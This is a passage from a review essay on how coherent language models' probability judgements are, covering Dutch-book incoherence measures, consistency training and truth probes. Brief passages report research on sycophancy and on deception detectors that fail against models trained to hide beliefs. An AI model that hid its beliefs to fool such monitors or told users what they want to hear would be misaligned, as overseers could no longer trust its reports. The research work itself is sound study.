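Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One of their checks used the rule

P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B).

The models' answers tended to make the left side too large. People make the same error, and hedging towards 0.5 would produce it. Suppose the three credences are really 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and each answer moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5. The answers become 0.32, 0.23 and 0.50, so the left side is 0.05 too high. If a rule has the same number of terms on each side, the effects of hedging cancel out, and both people and models do better on such rules. The larger models in each family came closer to satisfying the rules, but none satisfied them perfectly.

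In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing models by their logical consistency on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Paleka and colleagues applied the idea to forecasts in 2025. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that they found substantial violations of consistency even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

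The evidence on how well models update their credences is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger pretrained models updated more consistently with the theorem. But Filbry and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning updated inaccurately, whatever their family or release year, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2026) as reporting updates that depart from Bayes' rule. These findings can all be true because Imran and colleagues measured a correlation, which could be perfect even if a model always changed its credences by half as much as it should.

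### A hundredfold range on the same questions

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date. Each model received the stock's last 60 daily returns and had to forecast the next one, which could fall in any of four ranges. Excluding the combinations with none or all of the ranges, there are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 possible events, and the model assessed each in a separate session.

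A bettor could guarantee an average profit per dollar staked of $0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and $0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. This profit equals the distance from a model's answers to the nearest coherent credences, so making Mistral's answers coherent would mean changing at least one of the 14 by about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The data showed a clear difference in coherence for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but a clear difference in accuracy for only 32.

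The models' rankings by coherence and accuracy largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That would make coherence useful for predicting accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes, though memorization may have inflated the correlation. Some models' training data extended past the dates in the test, and a model that had memorized a return would be both accurate and coherent. Memorization can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, since OpenAI released it before the first of those dates. It was also more coherent than newer and generally stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general ability isn't a reliable guide to coherence on this task.

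GPT-OSS-120B did worse when more logical relations connected the questions. Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed and compared sets in which four joint events made up one simpler event with sets in which they didn't. The guaranteed profit was higher on the connected sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. These increases are small, but the guaranteed profit on the basic questions was only 0.002.

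### Remarks that shouldn't matter

Andrews and Sarkar also tested adding a short note from the user when asking GPT-OSS-120B for a forecast. Most of the seven notes made its answers less coherent, and some raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a significant effect. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but put the probability at around 70%.

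A figure like 70% could do this. Suppose a model would give an event 0.30 and its complement 0.70, and the note pulls each answer a quarter of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.40 and 0.70, which sum to 1.10.

The person's guesses could partly justify the inconsistent answers. Someone who guesses 70% for the event in one chat and 70% for its complement in another has supplied different evidence in each, so a coherent listener who gave the guesses any weight could respond differently. But the coffee and the note that the person's phone battery was at 70% aren't evidence about the event, and they also made the answers less coherent.

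Giving the model relevant information didn't reliably help either. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but telling the model to start from those frequencies and then apply its judgement made coherence much worse. Adding a news headline about the company also made it much worse.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. Other agents' answers are some evidence, so this isn't a failure of invariance, but it shows that answering consistently across repeated attempts is little guarantee that a model will keep its answer in a misleading context. Knowledge of related facts was a better predictor of whether an answer would hold up. When other agents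 misled Qwen2.5-32B, its accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the facts for which it knew the related facts best and by 25.7 points on those for which it knew them worst.

### Separating noise from incoherence

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which says that a credence should equal the weighted average of the credences one would have in each possible case. In one item, the model has to judge whether a fictional textile plant will close, using reports from news sources of uncertain reliability. The correct figures satisfy

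0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374.

Here 0.307 is the probability that the plant closes, and 0.258 is the probability that one source, the Gazette, is careful. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Potash asked each model for all five numbers in separate chats and compared its direct answer for the probability of closure with the average implied by the other four. A model could get every number wrong and still pass if its direct answer matched that average.

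A gap between the two sides can arise in two ways. **Rewording noise** is variation across wordings that averages out, while **persistent incoherence** is disagreement that remains under every wording tried. To tell them apart, Potash put some items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Imagine two models with these gaps, in percentage points, on one item:

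| | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Average | Average ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | +3 | +4 | +5 | +4 | 4 |

Asking model A repeatedly and averaging its answers would remove its gaps, because they scatter around zero. Averaging wouldn't fix model B, whose direct answer is too high under every wording. The last column doesn't show this difference, so the models look equally incoherent there.

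An average of three noisy gaps still contains some noise, with a third of the variance of a single gap, so Potash subtracts that much:

persistent part² = (average gap)² − (variance across wordings) / 3.

For B, the variance is 1, so the persistent part is the square root of 16 − 1/3, or about 4.0 points. For A, the variance is 36 and the result before taking the root is −12, which counts as zero. One item is far too few for a reliable estimate, so Potash pooled 83 checks per model.

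The average gap below is in percentage points, and the other two measures are in log-odds (logits). Near a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap (points) | Persistent part, with 95% interval | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
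| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini resemble the two imaginary models. They have the same average gap in log-odds, 0.26, and similar noise, but the persistent part of the gap is more than twice as large for Gemini. Applying the same correction to every item wouldn't remove it, because the direct answer was too high on some items and too low on others.

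Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though models from different companies differ in many other ways. A fairer comparison is between the three wordings of one question put to the same model. For all seven models, wordings that drew out more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise includes random variation that would appear even if the wording stayed the same. The three openings are also very similar, so a disagreement that persists across all of them might vanish or grow if the question were reworded more thoroughly.

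### Which equivalences researchers have tested

Li and colleagues come closest to a pure test of equivalence. Exactly one of three labels applies to each text in their study, so "the label is not X" is equivalent to "the label is Y or Z". They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text.

| Relation between the questions | Study | Result |
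|---|---|---|
| One quantity described in two ways | Filbry and colleagues | In separate chats, most models often gave different answers |
| Different openings to one question | Potash | Noise of 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds |
| "Not X" and "Y or Z" | Li and colleagues | Average difference of 0.060 for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen's token probabilities |
| A claim and its negation | Li and colleagues | Sum differs from 1 by 0.064 for Jev and 0.122 for Qwen's stated probabilities |
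| An event and the parts that make it up | Andrews and Sarkar | Guaranteed profit of 0.002 to 0.199 |
| Russian and English | Dragonevskiy | Average difference of 0.04 to 0.30 in four small models |

The evidence on translation is thin. The models Dragonevskiy tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and the Russian questions asked for "yes" or "no" while the English ones asked for "true" or "false", so the format changed along with the language. The differences also didn't shrink steadily with model size. They averaged 0.30 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 0.04 in the 3-billion one and 0.13 in the 7-billion one.

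None of these studies reports separate results for reordered conjunctions, converses such as "left of" and "right of", two names for one person, or claims that can be seen to be equivalent only through a proof. Results for reordered conjunctions would be especially informative, since almost nothing could justify answering "A and B" differently from "B and A". For decisions with equal payoffs, Smolin and Wilder found that framing had little effect on the strongest models.

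### Why the studies differ about the strongest models

Potash's two best models have an average gap of less than 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with Filbry and colleagues' finding that models break most rules in most scenarios. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Potash's prompts contain all the evidence, and some also state every probability, which makes the problem a calculation. If a model calculates correctly in two separate chats, its answers will agree, and on the simplest of these items every model's average gap was close to zero. A question about a future war doesn't contain enough information to determine a probability, so the model has to make a new estimate in each chat.

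Potash's results support this. Most models' gaps were larger when the claim had several linked parts, even if the prompt stated every probability. Haiku's gap averaged 0.38 in log-odds in that case. When the prompt also replaced the numbers with words such as "usually", the gaps grew further, to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

The studies also measure incoherence differently. If a model's credences in an event and its complement sum to 1.01 in every scenario, the model breaks the rule every time by a strict count, but its average error is only one percentage point. Li and colleagues also turned off Qwen's reasoning, while all of Potash's models reasoned before answering.

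A good result on one coherence rule may not extend to another. In a comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, GPT-5's credences in a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. But Jev, which also does fairly well on negations, gave three mutually exclusive labels credences that summed to 1.14 on average. Small excesses in each credence add up, so they are easier to see across three labels than across a pair.

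### Averaging and asking together

The simplest remedy is to ask several times and average the answers. If the errors are independent, averaging over *n* wordings divides the noise by √*n*, so nine wordings would reduce GLM's 0.53 to about 0.18. Averaging would not reduce Gemini's persistent 0.28, and it helps little with GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeats its answers.

Asking related questions together worked far better for that model. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events with looser logical relations made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone.

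Asking the questions together doesn't help with every model. When Li and colleagues put all ten of their questions about a text in one request to Jev, its error on negations stayed at 0.064. Its answers changed no more than when the researchers repeated a request, which suggests that Jev may process the questions independently even when it receives them together.

Asking questions jointly also requires knowing in advance which other claims are relevant. Someone who asks only whether a death toll will reach four figures doesn't benefit if the model would have been consistent when also asked about 1,000 deaths. And 14 coherent answers don't show that the model had a coherent view beforehand. It may have estimated the four basic ranges and added them up to get the rest, which is a sensible way to answer but tells us little about how it would answer a question about one event alone.

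### Projection onto coherent credences

A researcher can instead collect separate answers and replace them with the nearest coherent credences. If nearness is measured by squared distance, this guarantees a better Brier score, but it can still turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a claim is true, and a model gives it 0.55 under one wording and 0.35 under another. Replacing both with 0.45 lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.625 to 0.605, but it moves the first answer to the wrong side of 0.5.

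When Dragonevskiy applied projection to an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, reconciling claims with their negations raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling paraphrases lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%.

Another option is to use only one route to an answer. This would make a model coherent, but it is risky without an answer key because the more accurate route can differ between models. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compares two routes in Jev and a small open model called Laya. The models classified requests directly into one of 150 specific types. They also estimated the probability of each of ten broad categories, and then of each type within a category. Multiplying those two gives a second probability for every type. Using the second set of probabilities instead of the direct answers lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and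 raised Laya's by 21.3.

### Training for coherence

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for answering consistently across contexts, because writers disagree, and a model that predicts their text perfectly may give different answers in different contexts. Dragonevskiy points out that more data won't change this, since training never compares the model's answers about the same claim across contexts.

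Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, propose to make that comparison part of training. Developers usually score each answer separately. Pres and colleagues add a score for how well answers to related questions fit together, so that training maximises

ordinary score + λ × (average consistency score).

The consistency score might be 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they conflict, and λ sets how much agreement counts. The related questions could be paraphrases, translations or versions in which the user reveals a different opinion. With the last kind, the method could target *sycophancy*, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than specifying the right answer. They don't want perfect consistency, and they warn that a model might score well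 by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict, or might lose flexibility that some tasks need.

Andrews supplies a specific consistency score for probabilities, and it needs no answer key:

1. Generate a set of events whose logical relations are known, such as the combinations of four ranges.
2. Describe the events in several wordings and ask the model for a probability for each, keeping it in the same role throughout.
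3. Compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against the answers.
4. Use that profit as a penalty in training.

If the profit is zero, no other test of the same answers could find them incoherent, whereas checking only a few rules might miss an incoherence. The penalty also changes smoothly with the answers, so a small improvement gets a small reward. Different answers to paraphrases of the same question count as violations. Andrews says the penalty can't be the only goal, because a model could be perfectly coherent and hold terrible beliefs.

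Coherence can also improve when training doesn't target it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and that the models' forecasts became more consistent as well.

LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build coherence into a system it calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. According to Potash, a Predictor estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, including possible explanations of the data. It can answer a question directly or average over explanations that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. In the textile plant example, "the Gazette is careful" would be one such explanation. If the Predictor is coherent, both methods give the same answer.

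The training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among the explanations, and its only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the credences that result from updating correctly on the data. In principle, this rules out credences that are coherent but ignore the data, because they would score worse than the posterior. However, the guarantee applies only at the exact minimum, and a bounded reasoner can't in general compute an exact posterior. Experiments are needed to find out how coherent and accurate a Predictor would be near the minimum.

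Potash found that today's models, which have had no such training, gave an average over cases that was closer to the truth than their direct answer on only 39% to 49% of checks. So averaging would do little to improve current models' accuracy, and a system built on a model with persistent incoherence would have errors that more sampling can't remove.

### Making a model consistently wrong

A model can avoid a consistency penalty by making its wrong answers agree with one another, as Dragonevskiy's experiments show. In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts while penalising any mismatch between a claim and its negation, or between the Russian and English versions of a claim. The typical guaranteed profit on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that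 a collapsed model might give every claim a credence near 0.5, or give extreme credences that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

The second experiment added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth the researcher knew. Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability. Across all ten, the profit on negations averaged 0.0015, the profit across languages averaged 0.041, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%. For models trained on the facts alone, the profit across languages was 0.116, above the untrained model's 0.097, and accuracy was 83.2%. The Brier penalty alone didn't reduce the profit across languages, so the consistency penalty contributed to the reduction. The method was less reliable in a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four ended with 51% accuracy on the facts, hardly better than guessing.

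Agreement with known facts therefore seems to prevent most of the damage, at least on the subjects those facts cover. A model could still learn to be consistently wrong on questions nobody can answer yet, which are the ones where coherence is most attractive as a training signal. Pres and colleagues also cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built to study such flaws. Consistency training does not inherently favor the better of two conflicting tendencies.

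A related worry is that training removes a useful warning of error. In every model Potash tested, a large gap between the direct answer and the average over cases went with a large error. For Gemini, the average error in log-odds was 0.41 when the gap was at most 0.1, and 1.68 when it was above 0.5. Two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, which makes part of this relationship unavoidable but also lets the gap be used to detect errors without an answer key.

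Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.70 when asked directly, but averaging its answers over cases gives 0.40, and 0.70 is right. Training could close the gap by raising the second answer, lowering the first, or moving both to 0.55. Only the first change makes the model better, but all three remove the inconsistency that showed something was wrong. Joint questions and projection can also hide the inconsistency, but a researcher using them can first ask the questions separately and record the disagreement.

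Training offers no such second look, so developers need some checks that they never train on. Dragonevskiy's second experiment included a check for failures of transitivity, which the training never penalised. An example is being confident that A is higher than B and B is higher than C, but not that A is higher than C. The profit from such failures still fell, from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015. There would be no reason to expect this improvement if training had only hidden the disagreement on the questions it penalised. The starting figure was tiny, though, so the result is encouraging for this small model but only weak evidence of how a much more capable one would respond to the same training.

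## What belief probes measure

A model trained to answer consistently may still process two wordings of the same claim differently internally, and asking more questions may not reveal the difference. A probe uses the model's activations instead of its answers. Researchers train some truth probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, and others without labels, on the assumption that beliefs obey a rule of coherence.

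### Training with labels

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled about 6,000 short statements on six topics. The statements included "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network to turn the model's activations into a number close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Such probes usually use the activations at the end of the sentence, because those activations can reflect the whole claim.

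Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning about one topic. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B. These probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

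| Topic of the test | Original statements | Negations, after training without any | Negations, after training that included negations on the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negations were true, so guessing would get 50% right. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so it would get exactly one of them right. Its 82% accuracy on scientific facts would become 18% on their negations. The actual probes did better than that but worse than guessing.

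A probe that detects "true and contains no negation" fits the original labels as well as one that detects truth, so those labels couldn't have ruled it out. Researchers can add training statements that distinguish truth from other properties they think of, but they can only use statements they are sure are true or false, and those rarely distinguish truth from popular opinion.

Even an accurate probe might not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

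### Training with a rule of coherence

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that would work on questions people can't label. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Answer each question both ways to make a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
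2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from the first and the average "No" activations from the second, to hide which word each text ends with.
3. Use a logistic probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the text is true, *p*(*x*⁺) or *p*(*x*⁻).
4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

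(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as coherence requires of a claim and its negation. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would incur no penalty from this term, so the second term, for confidence, penalises it by 0.25 per question. The confidence term is zero for a probe that gave 0 to everything, but the consistency term penalises that probe by 1 per question.

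In effect, the method defines the model's belief as whatever feature of its activations satisfies one coherence condition with readings near 0 and 1, since nothing in the loss refers to truth or to the model's behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it doesn't measure credence. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent but have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the readings towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate, which made 50% the lowest possible score.

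Across ten sets of questions, Burns and colleagues found that the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers, and that the probes' accuracy varied about half as much with the choice of prompt. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on that model didn't fall.

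### Other features that satisfy the rule

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe's readings averaged at least 0.97 for sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 for those with one. The probe was detecting the word "not", even though the subtraction in step 2 should have hidden it.

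Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. A probe can achieve zero loss, the lowest possible, by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If *h* is 1 when the question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has zero loss because its two readings sum to 1 and one of them is 0. A second theorem shows that we can take any trained probe, even an imperfect one, and reverse its answers to any chosen questions by replacing both readings with 1 minus themselves, without changing a symmetric version of the loss.

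The theorems show that such probes exist but not that training will find them, because a linear probe can only use features that are easy to read from the activations. To create such a feature, Farquhar and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word every time. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

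Standard clustering methods, which have no consistency term, gave similar results. This suggests that the coherence condition had little effect and that the probes found whichever feature was most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that step 2 removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and that the method then assumes, without stating so, that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

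Adding more coherence conditions would exclude some of these features but could never leave only belief. A probe that obeyed every axiom and was certain about every claim would assign each claim a 1 or a 0 in a logically consistent way, like the reasoner that fixes one truth assignment in advance. Its readings would describe one complete way things could be, but coherence alone would not show whether that was the actual world or the world of a consistent piece of fiction.

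### What later probes fixed

Probes now mostly avoid the earlier failures on negated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on statements about cities together with their negations, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the probes were 96% accurate in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 99% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one, while a classifier given only the words was 50% accurate. Accuracy depends heavily on the variety of the training statements. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on claims that one number is larger than another and tested them on claims that one is smaller, accuracy was 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

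Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why probes get negations backwards. They found two relevant directions in the activations. One separates true from false in all statements, and the other does so in affirmative statements but points the opposite way in negated ones. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that mixes the two directions gives a reading of roughly

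*at* + *bts*,

which is (*a* + *b*)*t* for affirmative statements and (*a* − *b*)*t* for negated ones. If *b* is larger than *a*, the probe ranks negated statements the wrong way round. Affirmative examples can't reveal this, because they depend only on the sum of *a* and *b*. Training on both kinds of statement favours a probe with a small *b*.

The mixture that a probe measures also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes separated true from false negations almost perfectly but with the labels swapped, classifying true negations as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, the probes labelled them correctly. This is consistent with the model first representing the "not" separately from the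 statement it negates and combining the two in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues also found that probes were reliable mainly for recalled facts. The probes generalised much less well to claims like "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", which take several steps to check. We should expect this from a reasoner with limited computation. A probe reads a single pass through the layers, and if the model hasn't worked out whether the claim is true by then, a low score may correctly reflect that it has not formed a belief.

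Probes have also confused truth with features other than negation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". A probe trained in the style of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger, and adapted to chats, scored the correct answer higher in only about 10% of such pairs. It seems to have been detecting obedience, so the researchers added training examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. The new probe scored the correct answer higher in every pair, though they expect other confusions to remain. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that probes and similar tools for detecting deception also did much worse on models trained to hide specific beliefs.

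### Rewording, reframing and stability

Even a probe that handles negation may respond to other changes of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, inverting the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes ranked at least 96% of true–false pairs correctly on one set of simple, unaltered statements. They did worse as the altered text became less probable under the model. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on each kind of altered text, so the probes' unfamiliarity with the alterations can't explain the drop. The model's own token probabilities for "true" and "false" also became less accurate, which suggests that part of the change was in the model, which may have failed to parse some garbled sentences.

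Milder rewording does less damage. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that adding phrases such as "Simply put" to answers, which is about the mildest rewording possible, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the part of Qwen2-7B's activations that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, changed which claims counted as true rather than how they were worded. They used fictional claims ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and invented ones ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). For 21 models, they retrained the probes with some of these claims labelled true and measured the share of factually true statements that the probes then stopped classifying as true. This share was under 2% for statements about cities, 4% for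 medical statements and 8% for definitions. They also put 100 such claims in a prompt and asked the models about factually true statements. With invented claims about cities, the typical model stopped accepting more than half of the truths it had accepted before, compared with about a quarter with fictional claims.

The two procedures changed different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the models' inner beliefs are stable and only their answers change. Retraining the probe did not change the activations, so the small percentages show that real truths are easy to separate from the rest under either set of labels. To learn whether 100 strange claims change the model's beliefs, we would have to read the probe with those claims in the prompt.

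Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up against the model's other views. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the belief about Norway more fragile. They define the stability of a believed claim *A* as the share of other claims *x*, among those the model doesn't disbelieve, for which

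P(*A* given *x*) > *t*,

where *t* is the lowest probability the probe gives to anything it classifies as believed. To estimate P(*A* given *x*), they read a probe on the sentence "Given *x*, *A*".

Across 12 models, the typical average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for definitions. The probability of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The readings satisfied the relevant coherence rules exactly for at most 0.21% of pairs, but their typical distance from coherence was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. The absolute stability scores mean little alone, because estimating the conditional probabilities another way pushed the scores towards 1.

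The measure has some connection with behaviour. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when a user challenged the model. This held in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11.

### Whether role-play changes the reading

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether the readings of truth probes shift to match the character's beliefs. The researchers scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far each kind of training moved false claims towards 1. They also had the model assert false claims and then challenged it. The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

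| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a historical figure's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the figure's character and outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training that makes a model broadly misaligned | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern claims that the historical figure would have believed. In the last row, the shift is for claims that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them, while the other numbers cover a wider range of falsehoods. Simply telling the model to play a historical figure made it adopt the identity every time but hardly changed the readings.

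The first row is a plausible case of acting without believing, since the probe and the behaviour agree. The second is harder to interpret because the model defended the character's false claims most of the time and reasoned from them, yet the training moved the probe readings by only about an eighth of the distance between typical false and true statements. If beliefs are whatever best predicts behaviour, the model had come to believe many of those claims and the probe largely failed to detect the change. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may be tracking something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

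### A dilemma about invariance

If belief is hyperintensional, a model can have different attitudes to equivalent claims. The claims still have the same truth value, so they have the same label in any correctly labelled training set.

Suppose a model, like Penny, agrees that furze has yellow flowers but not that gorse does. It says "yes" to the first claim and "no" to the second, and plans a yellow garden with furze but without gorse. Furze and gorse are the same shrub, so a truth probe trained with labels is fully accurate only if it classifies both claims as true. It may do so if the activations at "gorse" contain enough information to identify the shrub, even if the model never uses that information to answer or plan. The probe would then have recovered the truth conditions of the gorse claim but not the model's attitude to it.

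A researcher could train a probe to give equivalent formulations *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same probability by adding a term such as (*p*(*x*₁) − *p*(*x*₂))² to the loss. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this works well. Rewording moves the activations only in directions unrelated to meaning, so the probe can ignore those directions without losing information about meaning. But if the model's attitude does depend on the wording, the added term trains the probe to ignore that too, which can make the model's beliefs look more coherent than they are.

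The extra term would not fully solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found. It would exclude rivals such as "commonly believed", because some claims are commonly believed while their equivalents are not. But it would also exclude the model's own beliefs wherever the model believes one claim and not its equivalent. And it would not exclude rivals such as truth in a consistent fiction, where equivalent claims always have the same truth value.

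An unconstrained probe has the opposite risk. Its readings for two wordings may differ because the model's attitudes differ or because the probe responds to some feature of the wording, as the early probes responded to "not".

| | The model treats the wordings alike | The model treats them differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings agree** | Correct | The probe hides a real difference |
| **Readings differ** | The probe tracks wording | Correct |

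The readings identify the row but not the column, so we need evidence from outside the probe. How much this matters depends on the kind of equivalence. If two claims differ only in capitalization or the order of a conjunction, then under most theories a rational believer wouldn't distinguish them. But a model might, and an invariant probe would hide this fault. If the claims are mathematically equivalent, a fully accurate and invariant probe would read every theorem as certain, but no bounded model could be certain of every theorem.

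### Tests that would separate the cases

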